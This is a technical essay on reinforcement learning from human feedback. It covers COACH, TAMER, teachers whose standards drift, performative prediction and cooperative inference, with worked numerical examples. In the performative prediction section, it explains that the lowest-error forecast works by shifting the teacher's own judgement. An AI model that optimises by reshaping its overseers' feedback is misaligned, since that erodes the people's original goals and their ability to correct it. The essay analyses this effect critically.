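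A learner praised for the middle action can still move on to the best one. Suppose it takes the worst action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so that V = 0.75. The advantages of the worst, middle and best actions are then −0.75, +4.25 and +9.25. With a softmax policy, an action's preference score changes on average in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which gives −0.68, +0.21 and +0.46. The best action's score therefore rises more than twice as fast as the middle one's. If the learner does settle into the middle action, praise for that action disappears, while the best action still receives +5.

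### When the teacher's picture of the learner is out of date

Whether a teacher's lag behind the learner matters depends on which part of the advantage is out of date.

Suppose a dog chooses between two gates. The left gate gives a sure reward of 5, and the right gate leads to a yard where the dog makes a second choice, worth either 10 or 0. At first the dog chooses correctly in the yard 20% of the time, so the right gate is worth 2 on average. With practice this rises to 90%, and the gate is worth 9. The dog still picks each gate half the time. The last column shows the average change in its preference for the right gate, before multiplying by α.

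| What the teacher uses | Feedback for left | Feedback for right | Change in preference for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Q, current baseline of 7 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Current Q, old baseline of 3.5 | +1.5 | +5.5 | +1 |
| Old Q, old baseline of 3.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

With an old baseline, the teacher praises both gates, but the average change stays the same because the gap between the two scores does. An old Q, however, leads the teacher to push the dog away from the better gate. The problem with an old Q arises when practice at a later step changes the value of an earlier one. It can't arise in the garden example, because the dog always finishes a route it starts and the value of each first step stays fixed.

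A baseline that does no harm on average can still affect individual runs. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update and makes much larger changes when the learner takes a rare action. In one test, two actions paid 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so the learner received positive feedback of 2 or 1 whatever it did. They ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action, with the highest rate at the largest step size. In those runs, positive feedback made the learner more likely to repeat the worse action until it stopped trying the better one.

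Using V as the baseline avoided this trap in Chung and colleagues' plotted runs of a three-action problem. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this baseline can ensure convergence to the best policy for this variant. A teacher whose standard lags behind an improving learner sets the baseline too low, which is the risky direction. The danger is smaller for the ordinary gradient in COACH's theorem, since Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for it in the two-action problem.

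### What eligibility traces change

People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and a fast learner has moved on by then. Real-time COACH, the version for such learners, therefore matches feedback to an action from a few steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λ·e + ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a), then Δθ = α · f · e

A λ of 0 gives credit only to the action being judged, while a λ near 1 spreads credit far into the past.

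If the feedback is the exact advantage, traces do not bias the update. In any state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the learner's own action probabilities, so feedback on later actions adds noise to the credit for an earlier action but does not change that credit on average. Shah and colleagues use this in their proof for advantage feedback.

An out-of-date baseline breaks this cancellation. Feedback in a later state s′ then averages V(s′) − v(s′), and the learner's earlier action affects which state it reaches. Suppose the sure reward behind the left gate is 12 instead of 5, which makes left the better choice. The dog now earns 9 on average in the yard, but the teacher still expects 2, so feedback there averages +7. With λ = 0.9, the trace passes 6.3 of this back to the right gate. The right gate's apparent value becomes 15.3, so the dog learns to prefer it to the 12 on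 the left. The teacher can therefore choose any baseline for the basic update but not for the version with traces.

### What the theorem covers

COACH's proof covers only teachers whose feedback is a function of the learner's current policy and whose goal is fixed, so it excludes teachers who get tired, change their goal, or follow a learning rule of their own.

The size of the feedback matters as well as its sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to deep networks, restricts feedback to −1, 0 or 1 and treats it only as a guide to direction. Subtracting a baseline cannot turn both 5 and 10 into +1, so this feedback does not generally meet the theorem's condition. Suppose an action gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 20 points the tenth time. Its average value is −1.1. A teacher who gives +1 for each gain and −1 for each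 loss would give it an average score of +0.8, so the learner would prefer it to a safe action worth 0. Real-time COACH reduces this problem by adding up repeated button presses, if the teacher presses more often for larger effects.

### E-COACH and discounted reward

Shah and colleagues modified COACH because the original ignores the discount factor γ when it weights its updates. Their version, Episodic COACH or E-COACH, counts the steps t since the start of the episode, sets λ to 1, and uses

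Δθ = α · γᵗ · f · e

The three convergence theorems from the first section apply to this version. Under reward feedback, the teacher reports only the immediate reward, and the trace passes later rewards back to earlier actions with the correct discount. The average update is then the policy gradient, so the learner reaches a local optimum or a saddle point. Advantage feedback gives the same average update because later advantages cancel. Under policy feedback, the teacher gives 1 when an action matches a fixed target policy and 0 otherwise.

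The theorem for policy feedback is limited because it assumes that E-COACH gets close to a globally optimal policy for collecting ones, while the gradient argument establishes only convergence to a local optimum. The proof also assumes that feedback never stops. If it stops when the dog reaches its bowl, the target policy may not collect the most. With γ = 0.9, a dog two steps from the bowl collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by walking straight there, while a dog that steps forward and back forever collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. Such reward cycles also occur with human trainers.

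Shah and colleagues use a five-state example to show how the original COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy. Going left from the start earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With discount factor γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. But when the feedback is the reward and the trace doesn't decay, the original algorithm compares the undiscounted totals, 14 and 10, and learns to go left whatever γ is. Setting the trace's decay parameter λ to γ would fix this example, but it wouldn't correct how much weight the algorithm gives to decisions made late in an episode.

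That weighting matters even for a perfect advantage teacher. The theorem gives less weight to later states through the factor γᵗ, but a learner that updates equally at every step does not. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that without this factor the average update need not be the gradient of any function. In one example, γ is 0 and a single parameter sets the chance of taking action A in each of two successive states. A earns 2 more than the alternative in the first state and 4 less in the second. Only the first state should count at γ = 0, but the update counts both and drives the learner away from A. The resulting policy is the worst possible with discounting. It is also the worst without discounting, because A leads to a much larger reward later.

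A γ of 0 is extreme, and the failure depends on the two states sharing a parameter. When each state has its own parameters, leaving out γᵗ only changes how fast the learner improves there. Including γᵗ also has a drawback, because with γ = 0.9 a decision at step 50 has about 0.5% of the weight of the first. For the original COACH, Shah and colleagues accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument for convergence under advantage feedback, although their own abstract lists advantage among the types of feedback for which COACH can behave suboptimally. Nota and Thomas's result suggests that this caution is justified when the learner discounts future reward and uses shared parameters.

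### How praise can make TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method for maximising long-term reward, on a simulated grid. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times. COACH did best when the feedback was the advantage. TAMER failed to improve over 100 episodes in 29% of runs, and Q-learning still did poorly in 14%. When the feedback was a fixed score for each action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. However, the paper gives the simulated TAMER's update as a running sum of feedback, without the subtraction that makes TAMER a regression. Unless this is a misprint, the comparison did not test TAMER as Knox and Stone defined it.

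The clearest example of TAMER's weakness comes from a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first gave it many rapid rewards for staying, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

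A teacher who tapers feedback by giving weaker praise can undo what TAMER has learned. Suppose TAMER's estimate for staying is 10, its estimate for moving forward is 4, and α = 0.7. A single reward of +1 for staying changes that estimate to 10 + 0.7 × (1 − 10) = 3.7, so moving forward now has the higher estimate. With α = 0.2, the same reversal takes five such rewards. Tapering by going silent doesn't cause this problem, because TAMER ignores silence. In COACH's basic update, by contrast, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

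### The TurtleBot study

In the main robot study, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including following a ball, hiding from it, and moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. TAMER learned the three behaviours that the trainer taught directly but failed at the two that combined simpler ones. To teach one of those two, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave +4 to reinforce the whole approach.

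The study had one trainer, a co-author of the paper who knew how to use tapering and differential feedback. Its results are qualitative, with no success rates or repeated trials. They show that a skilled trainer could teach a real robot this way, but not how well COACH would work for other people. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write that COACH's performance relative to later versions of TAMER and to standard reinforcement learning remains unclear.

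The robot also departed from the theorem's update by changing the preference score of the chosen action directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. The two updates agree on average if the feedback is the exact advantage, but if the teacher's standard is too low, the robot's version gives an extra boost to the actions it already takes most often. The traces are a further departure from the theorem's basic update. Feedback of +4 used λ = 0.9999, and at 33 milliseconds per step the credit for an action takes almost four minutes to fade by half, longer than any of the training sessions. One +4 press therefore rewarded nearly everything the robot had done since training began.

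## Convergence when the teacher follows a learning rule of its own

COACH's theorem doesn't cover a teacher who revises requests or standards by a separate learning rule. In that case, it helps to treat the teacher and learner as one dynamical system, in which a single rule determines their next joint state from the current one. Of two such systems small enough to solve by hand, one can fail to converge and the other converges to the wrong state.

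### A teacher who over-corrects

Suppose a teacher wants the dog to pass 80 cm from the flowers, and the dog currently walks along their edge, at 0 cm. Each round, the dog moves a fraction a of the way to the distance the teacher asks for. The teacher exaggerates, asking for the target plus c times the shortfall. If the shortfall is e, the request lies (1 + c)·e away from the dog. The dog covers a fraction a of that, so the new shortfall is

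e′ = [1 − a(1 + c)] · e

With a = 0.5, the outcome depends on how much the teacher exaggerates. Negative distances are inside the flowerbed.

| c | Multiplier | Dog's distance, round by round (cm) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 80, 80, 80, 80 | Immediate success |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0, 120, 60, 90, 75 | Damped swings |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 160, 0, 160, 0 | Endless swings |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0, 200, −100, 350, −325 | Divergence |

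A teacher who doesn't exaggerate (c = 0) only halves the shortfall each round, so some exaggeration helps. The pair settles if c is below 2/a − 1, which is 3 for this dog and 19 for a slower one with a = 0.1. The pair can therefore stop settling when the learner speeds up, even if the teacher's habits stay the same. At c = 2, raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the multiplier from −0.5 to −1.4. Delay also lowers the limit on c, which drops from 3 to 2 for a = 0.5 if the teacher works from the previous round's shortfall. Whenever the swings die out, the dog ends up at 80 cm.

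### A standard that slides towards the learner

Now suppose the teacher judges the learner against a standard s, which starts at 1, while the learner's performance x starts at 0. The learner moves towards the standard, and the teacher, seeing what the learner can do, lets the standard move towards the learner:

x′ = x + a(s − x)
s′ = s + b(x − s)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the gap between the learner and the standard shrinks by 15% each round. The learner's gain and the standard's loss cancel in the sum b·x + a·s, so the sum stays at its starting value of 0.1. When the two meet at a value m, the sum equals 0.15m, so m = 2/3.

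The teacher and learner have converged, and the teacher has no complaint, but the learner is a third short of what the teacher first wanted. Any value at which the two agree is a fixed point, so where they stop depends on where they started and how fast each adapts.

An observer could not tell this from the teacher's feedback. If the feedback is the size of the gap, its values are 1, 0.85, 0.72 and so on. A learner with a = 0.15 and a teacher whose standard never changes would produce the same sequence, and the learner would end at 1. A learner that never changes and a teacher with b = 0.15 would also produce it, but the teacher's standard would fall to 0.

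Steadily pulling the standard back toward the original goal corrects the outcome. Adding k(1 − s) to the standard's update leaves x = s = 1 as the only fixed point, however small k is, but a weak pull works slowly. With k = 0.01, the learner is at 0.70 and the standard at 0.72 after 30 rounds, so they appear to have settled. The remaining shortfall then halves only about every 106 rounds, and the learner reaches 0.95 around round 300. Occasional resets also move the pair toward the goal. If the teacher rereads the original brief after the pair has met at 2/3 and resets the standard to 1, they next meet at 8/9, and after another reset they meet at 26/27.

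### When one side changes much more slowly

A slower teacher moves less before the pair meets. With b = 0.005 instead of 0.05, they meet at 0.95. Vivek Borkar's two-timescale theorem of 1997 gives general conditions under which a difference in speed makes two noisy learning rules converge together. Both sides' steps must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that neither side stalls early, and the slow side's steps must become negligible compared with the fast side's. With the slow side held fixed, the fast side must settle on a single point that varies smoothly with the slow side's position. With the fast side always at that point, the slow side must also settle on a single point. If the updates also stay bounded and the noise averages out, both sides converge to these points with probability 1.

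The sliding standard fails one of these conditions because it has no single resting point. A fast learner matches whatever standard the teacher sets, and the standard stops moving once it is matched, so it can settle at many different levels. With the steady pull, it can settle at only one.

Either the teacher or the learner can be the one that adapts faster. Proofs for actor-critic learners usually make the critic faster, so a person in the critic's place would have to re-estimate the learner's prospects faster than those prospects change. A slower teacher would have to revise standards more and more gradually as training goes on. A teacher who tightens every standard in the last week before a deadline breaks this condition. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, cite work by Zrnic and colleagues in which separating the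 speed of a model's updates from the speed of people's responses stabilised learning.

### When both sides follow their own gradient

If the two sides learn at similar speeds, each may simply take a small step that improves its own objective, as though the other were standing still. Simultaneous steps of this kind can go round in circles. Take the first section's cycle, in which praise falls as the dog improves and rises as it gets worse. Let x be the dog's care and y the teacher's praise, each measured from its usual level:

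x′ = x + η·y
y′ = y − η·x

Each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With a step size of η = 0.1, the swings grow by about 0.5% a round and are 64% larger after 100 rounds. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it. If both sides also drift back towards their usual levels by 1% of the distance each round, the swings shrink by about 0.5% a round.

The swings arise because the dog's step raises the product x·y while the teacher's step lowers it. When both sides improve the same function, sufficiently small simultaneous steps don't produce such cycles. In the sliding-standard pair, for example, learner and teacher both reduce (s − x)². But this function measures only how closely they agree, so agreeing at 2/3 minimizes it as well as agreeing at 1 does.

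### Retraining on data that respond to the learner

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data they are next trained on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In teaching, the model is the learner, and the data are the labels or demonstrations that a person gives after seeing what it does. Retraining means repeatedly finding the model that best fits the latest data and showing it to people. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it brings about.

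Their theorem depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most

ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point. The over-correcting teacher is a special case in which, with squared loss, β/γ is 1 and the teacher's sensitivity is c. A learner that retrains completely has a = 1, so the earlier formula gives a multiplier of −c. Both calculations therefore give the same condition for convergence, c < 1.

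Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the data are 1 when the model is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A teacher who only calls "wider" or "closer" behaves like this. The teacher's response jumps at the threshold however small the learner's change is, so no finite ε bounds it.

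Retraining can converge to a stable point that does not have the lowest loss. Their biased-coin example can be recast as a learner that forecasts whether a teacher will approve of a path. When the forecast is an uninformative 50%, the teacher approves of 70% of sunny paths and 30% of shaded ones. Moving the forecast away from 50% moves the teacher's approval rate in the same direction, by a fifth as much.

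| Learner's strategy | Forecast for sunny paths | Teacher's approval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the teacher's original rate | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The forecast with the lowest error is exaggerated, because exaggeration makes the teacher easier to predict. It is also the furthest from the teacher's original judgement. This point is usually called "performatively optimal", but that criterion rewards the learner for shifting the teacher, which someone training an agent normally doesn't want. Anagnostides and colleagues match stable points to Nash equilibria, where each side responds to the other's current strategy, and optimal points to Stackelberg equilibria, where the learner commits first and anticipates the teacher's response.

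The two points lie close together when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by a multiple of ε/γ. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the loss including people's response has a single minimum if ρ is below 1/2 and the data's response meets a further condition. This makes the minimum much easier to find.

A fixed share of data from outside the loop makes retraining more stable. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), a share α of the data does not depend on the model, and the multiplier falls to (1 − α)ρ. An over-correcting teacher with c = 1.5 drives a fully retraining learner further from the target each round. If half the lessons are fixed examples at the target, the error shrinks by a quarter each round. In the forecasting example, taking half the labels from the teacher's original judgements moves the stable forecast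 from 75% to 72%. It stays above 70% because the forecast still influences the other half of the labels.

### When no single model is stable

Above ρ = 1, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one, even approximately, is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. This is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem for which no efficient algorithm was known. The result holds even with squared loss and a linear response. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With a single parameter and a continuous response, repeatedly halving the interval finds a stable point quickly.

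Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. Their learner keeps every model it has deployed and picks one at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from deploying the mixture.

The proof uses regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard algorithms guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero on any sequence of data, including one that people produce in response to the learner. After T rounds, the mixture is therefore stable to within the regret divided by T, on average over the randomness in the data, however people respond. In the threshold example, a learner that fits all past answers instead of only the latest one produces the sequence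 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, which approaches 1/2.

The argument also works when the data depend on the whole history, so it covers a teacher who tires, learns or changes goals. It is this general because its guarantee is weak, since the comparison takes the data as they came and ignores how the teacher would have responded to a different learner. The sliding-standard pair passes this test at 2/3, and Farina and Perdomo note that in some problems the stable solutions have the highest possible loss when the loss accounts for how people respond.

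Several parties can also learn at once, each from data that all of them influence. A teacher who keeps refitting a mental model of the learner could be one of these parties. Earlier theorems required the square root of the sum of the parties' squared ρ values to be below 1. Two parties with ρ = 0.6 meet this condition, with a value of 0.85, but three do not, with a value of 1.04. Farina and Perdomo don't need the condition if every party uses a low-regret algorithm, but a human teacher may not use one.

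Each deployment also takes up people's time. Ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of 10,000 deployments to reach an accuracy of 0.01. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that needs a number of deployments proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the inverse accuracy, ignoring smaller factors. For ten parameters, that is fewer than 100 deployments if constants are also ignored. They also show that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture their method finds gives a single stable model.

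### When the policy also decides what the learner meets

In reinforcement learning, a policy determines both which states the learner visits and how the teacher responds. Retraining methods for this setting usually maximize total reward minus a penalty, which *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as λ/2 times the sum of squared visit frequencies. The penalty provides the curvature needed for convergence, but it also rewards the learner for spreading its visits across states. A large λ therefore helps the teacher and learner converge, but moves the result away from maximizing total reward. Even without that distortion, the stable policies these methods aim for can be suboptimal, as *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

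Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies which kinds of stability a mixture of policies can achieve here. The learner uses Hedge, an algorithm that keeps a running total of each action's value in each state and strongly favours the actions with the highest totals. Its mixture always becomes locally stable, at a rate of 1/√T, however abruptly the environment responds. Local stability weights each state by how often the learner's own policies visit it, so a mixture can be locally stable even if there is a better route that the learner hardly ever tries. Global stability weights states by how often the alternative policy would visit them. Mandal's counterexample is a chain of states with a reward only at the end, where local stability is exactly achievable but every mixture misses global stability by a fixed amount.

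The obstacle to global stability is change in the transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads from one state to another. If ε_P limits how much these can vary, a simpler version of Hedge gets within a constant times γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability, where γ is now the discount factor. This bound can be weak. With γ = 0.9, the expression equals 900ε_P, but no policy can collect more than 10 in discounted reward, so ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.01.

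Mandal places no limit on how strongly the rewards respond to the policy. A teacher who only praises and scolds changes the rewards but not the garden, so ε_P is 0 and the mixture approaches global stability even if the teacher's feedback shifts sharply as the policy changes. A teacher who moves the flowerbeds to make the lesson easier changes the transitions and loses this guarantee. In both cases, "stable" means that no other policy would have earned more from the feedback the teacher gave, and that feedback may no longer reflect the original goal.

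### Bounds that grow with the teacher's drift

Some results do measure the learner against a fixed goal. In Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, the learner makes one attempt in each of K episodes, and M judges each say whether they prefer it to an attempt by a reference policy. An ideal judge with an unchanging goal defines success. The number ω caps each real judge's total deviation, adding up over all episodes the difference between that judge's probability of preferring the attempt and the ideal judge's. The learner's regret is then at most on the order of

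√(K/M) + ω

and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

With 10,000 episodes and four judges, the first term is 50. If each judge is off by 2 percentage points every time, ω is 200. Increasing the number of judges to 100 cuts the first term to 10, but ω stays at 200 because the bound allows for all the judges erring in the same direction. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner does even worse by treating every label as unbiased. Its regret is on the order of ω√K or K, whichever is smaller. Here K is smaller, so the learner may never improve on average.

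A drifting teacher is therefore tolerable if the drift eventually fades. In the sliding-standard example, the standard without a pull stays about a third below its original level, and the deviations add up to roughly 331 after 1,000 rounds and go on growing. With the pull of k = 0.01, they add up to 50 over the whole of training, however long it lasts. (These totals measure the standard itself, not the probability of preferring an attempt, but they accumulate in the same way.)

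Lee and Zrnic also give a bound that grows with total drift, but they measure regret against a moving target. As long as the multiplier stays below 1, the regret of retraining is at most a constant multiple of the starting distance plus the total distance that the stable point travels. A learner can therefore have low regret while the stable point it follows gets worse.

### Discounting old judgements

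A learner can also respond to drift by giving less weight to older labels. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The adapted version multiplies each comparison's weight by a fixed factor for every time step since the comparison was made. With a factor of 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

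For a simplified class of policies with d features, n comparisons spread evenly over time, and a known cap B on the total drift, the regret is at most on the order of d·√B·n^(−1/4), compared with a rate of n^(−1/2) for stationary preferences. With B fixed, halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. If B grows as fast as √n, more data no longer improves the bound. For the bound to keep shrinking, a human teacher would need to drift ever more slowly, and the learner would need to know the cap in advance.

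Son and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, using artificially changed preferences. When opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, the discounted version predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for methods that ignored time. Writing the date into the prompt made little difference. When the labels switched abruptly from one reward model to another, the discounted version's advantage was as much as 20 percentage points if the switch came late and affected most comparisons. With no drift, it matched ordinary DPO.

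The preferences in these experiments changed on a schedule, regardless of what the language model did, so the experiments test drift and not co-adaptation. Discounting old labels is right when the teacher has really changed their mind, but it can be wrong when the teacher's standard is sliding. Over the first 20 rounds of the earlier example, the teacher's standards average 0.77, while the latest is 0.68. A learner that discounts the old standards moves towards 0.68 and throws away the best evidence of the original goal.

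### Changing hints that leave the goal alone

In potential-based shaping, a fixed task reward holds the goal, so the teacher's ratings Φ can change without moving it if they meet Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 condition from the first section. Along a route from s₀ to s_N, the discounted hints add up to

γᴺΦ_N(s_N) − Φ₀(s₀)

because each rating in between appears once with a plus sign, when the learner arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the final state always has a rating of 0, the total depends only on the starting state's rating, so the hints cannot change which route is best.

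The points cancel only if the teacher uses the same rating when the dog arrives and when it leaves. Suppose the teacher gives a corner of the long loop a rating of 4 as the dog arrives, then lowers it to 1 and uses the new rating as the dog leaves. The dog keeps 3 points that should have cancelled. The loop, worth 4, now earns 7, which is more than the clean path's 6. A program can avoid this by storing the old rating, but a person giving live feedback from memory probably can't.

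The algebra holds for completed routes, regardless of why the ratings change. A learner that stores values step by step still has to learn from changing numbers, which is consistent with Bahrpeyma's caution about ratings that depend on the learner's policy.

People often want to give advice about actions rather than rate states. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn arbitrary advice into a changing potential over state-action pairs, and argued that it preserved the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 that it can change the best policy. When ratings attach to actions, the leftover term is −Φ(s,a), which depends on the learner's first action. If two actions are worth 6 and 4 and their ratings are 3 and 0, the learned values are 3 and 4, and the learner prefers the worse action. To correct this, the learner has to add the current rating back before choosing,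 which also removes the advice's effect on that choice. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative keeps the advice separate from the learned values and fades its influence to zero, so advice can guide early exploration without deciding the final policy.

### Whether adapting beats staying fixed

A teacher and a learning agent can converge and still do worse than if one of them had never adapted. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (Rabadi, 2016) compares co-adaptation with using a fixed decoder in brain-computer interfaces, where the decoder turns a patient's brain signals into movements while the patient learns to control it. Under the paper's theorem, co-adaptation is preferable when its measured loss, plus a safety margin, is below the lowest expected loss with a fixed decoder.

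The margin is large, at about 86 errors over 1,000 steps at 95% confidence, even if successive steps are independent. It grows in proportion to a measure of how strongly the steps depend on each other. If a fixed decoder would make 200 errors, the adaptive one must make fewer than 114, and tripling the margin would make the condition impossible to meet. The margin also looks too small for what the theorem claims, because the proof takes a bound for one patient strategy and applies it to the best of all strategies. Rabadi concedes that the expected loss with a fixed decoder is not available in general, so in most cases nobody could check the condition.

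### Which guarantees are left

Shaping with a teacher's ratings is still guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, provided that a fixed task reward defines the goal and the ratings cancel out. Low-regret algorithms also keep their guarantee with any teacher, but it applies to the feedback the teacher actually gave.

Convergence to a single policy is still guaranteed, but only if the teacher reacts mildly enough, or changes at a very different speed from the learner and has a unique resting point. The regret bound for a fixed goal also still holds, with an added term for the teacher's total drift, so average performance approaches the best possible only if the drift slows down.

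COACH's convergence theorem no longer applies once the teacher's goal changes, because the average update then follows the gradient of a different function each round. Guaranteeing that the learner reaches the original goal requires a fixed reference for that goal outside the loop, such as a fixed task reward, labels collected before training, or a written brief that the teacher keeps consulting.

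## Models in which teacher and learner reason about each other

The learners described so far fit or maximise whatever the teacher supplies. A learner can instead treat the teacher's choices as evidence about a goal. A literal learner takes each example or reward at face value, while a pragmatic learner assumes the teacher chose it to be informative. The pragmatic learner can therefore learn more from the same lesson, but it misreads teachers who weren't trying to convey information through their choices.

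### One round of mutual reasoning

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that must learn whether it may walk on grass. Suppose the learner knows that the path is always allowed and thinks the lawn is equally likely to be open or off limits. Both routes are equally quick, and the teacher demonstrates one walk.

A literal teacher just walks to the bowl. This teacher always takes the path if the lawn is off limits, and takes either route half the time if it is open. A literal dog that sees a walk on the path applies Bayes' rule:

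P(off limits | path) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3

A pedagogic teacher chooses walks for what they will teach. Suppose the teacher picks each walk in proportion to how strongly it would lead a literal dog to believe the truth. If the lawn is open, a walk across it makes the dog certain of that, while a walk on the path leaves the dog with a belief of only 1/3 that the lawn is open. The teacher therefore crosses the lawn with probability 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. A pragmatic dog takes the teacher's method into account. When it sees a walk on the path, it reasons that a teacher with an open lawn would probably have crossed it, and its belief that the lawn is off limits rises from 2/3 to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%.

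The teacher can then plan for the pragmatic dog, the dog can allow for that, and so on.

| Rounds of mutual reasoning | Chance that the teacher shows the lawn if it is open | Dog's belief that the lawn is off limits after a walk on the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 83% | 86% |
| 10 | 95% | 96% |

Both columns approach 100%, at which point a walk on the path simply means "keep off the grass".

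### When the reasoning converges

This process is called cooperative inference, and it grew out of models of human teaching by Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, write it as two linked equations for a hypothesis h and an example d:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)
P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d) · P(d)

Solving the teacher's and learner's equations means alternating between them until neither result changes. Yang and colleagues show that, with equal numbers of hypotheses and examples, all equally likely beforehand, both sides converge to the same table of probabilities if each hypothesis can be paired with a different compatible example. Communication becomes perfect only if there is exactly one such pairing. The garden example meets this condition because "off limits" can only go with the path, which leaves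 the lawn for "open".

*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) removed the need for equal numbers of examples and hypotheses. With uniform priors, the process converges for any finite table in which every hypothesis has a compatible example and every example fits some hypothesis. The result also varies continuously with the starting table, so teacher and learner can begin with slightly different tables and still nearly agree. How closely they agree depends on the kind of difference. In one of the paper's examples, strengthening an existing link between an example and a hypothesis by 0.5 changes the final probabilities by 0.034, while adding a new link of the same strength changes them by 0.155.

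In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues extended the method to unequal priors and proved the same continuity wherever the process converges. They also argue that models that stop after one or two rounds, as most applied ones do, are much more sensitive to mistakes about the other party. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) covers a series of lessons in which the teacher and learner both recompute the shared table each round.

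All of these results assume common ground, meaning that teacher and learner start from nearly the same table and priors and know that they do. All the rounds take place before the teacher shows anything, so the two converge only on how to interpret an example. This does not guarantee that a training loop will converge.

### A shared reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching and acting as one game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming they act optimally for themselves. In the cooperative version (CIRL), a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The shared reward gives the human an incentive to teach and the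 robot an incentive to learn, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

Finding the best pair of policies for the teacher and robot reduces to a single-agent planning problem with a partly hidden state. The robot only has to track the current state and its belief about θ, which encodes the teacher's goals. Since θ never changes, the model covers a teacher who adapts demonstrations but not one who changes goals.

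Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why an optimal demonstration can be a poor lesson. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
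| 2 staples | 1.02 | Staples are better | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | Both are equally good | 50 of each | 50 |

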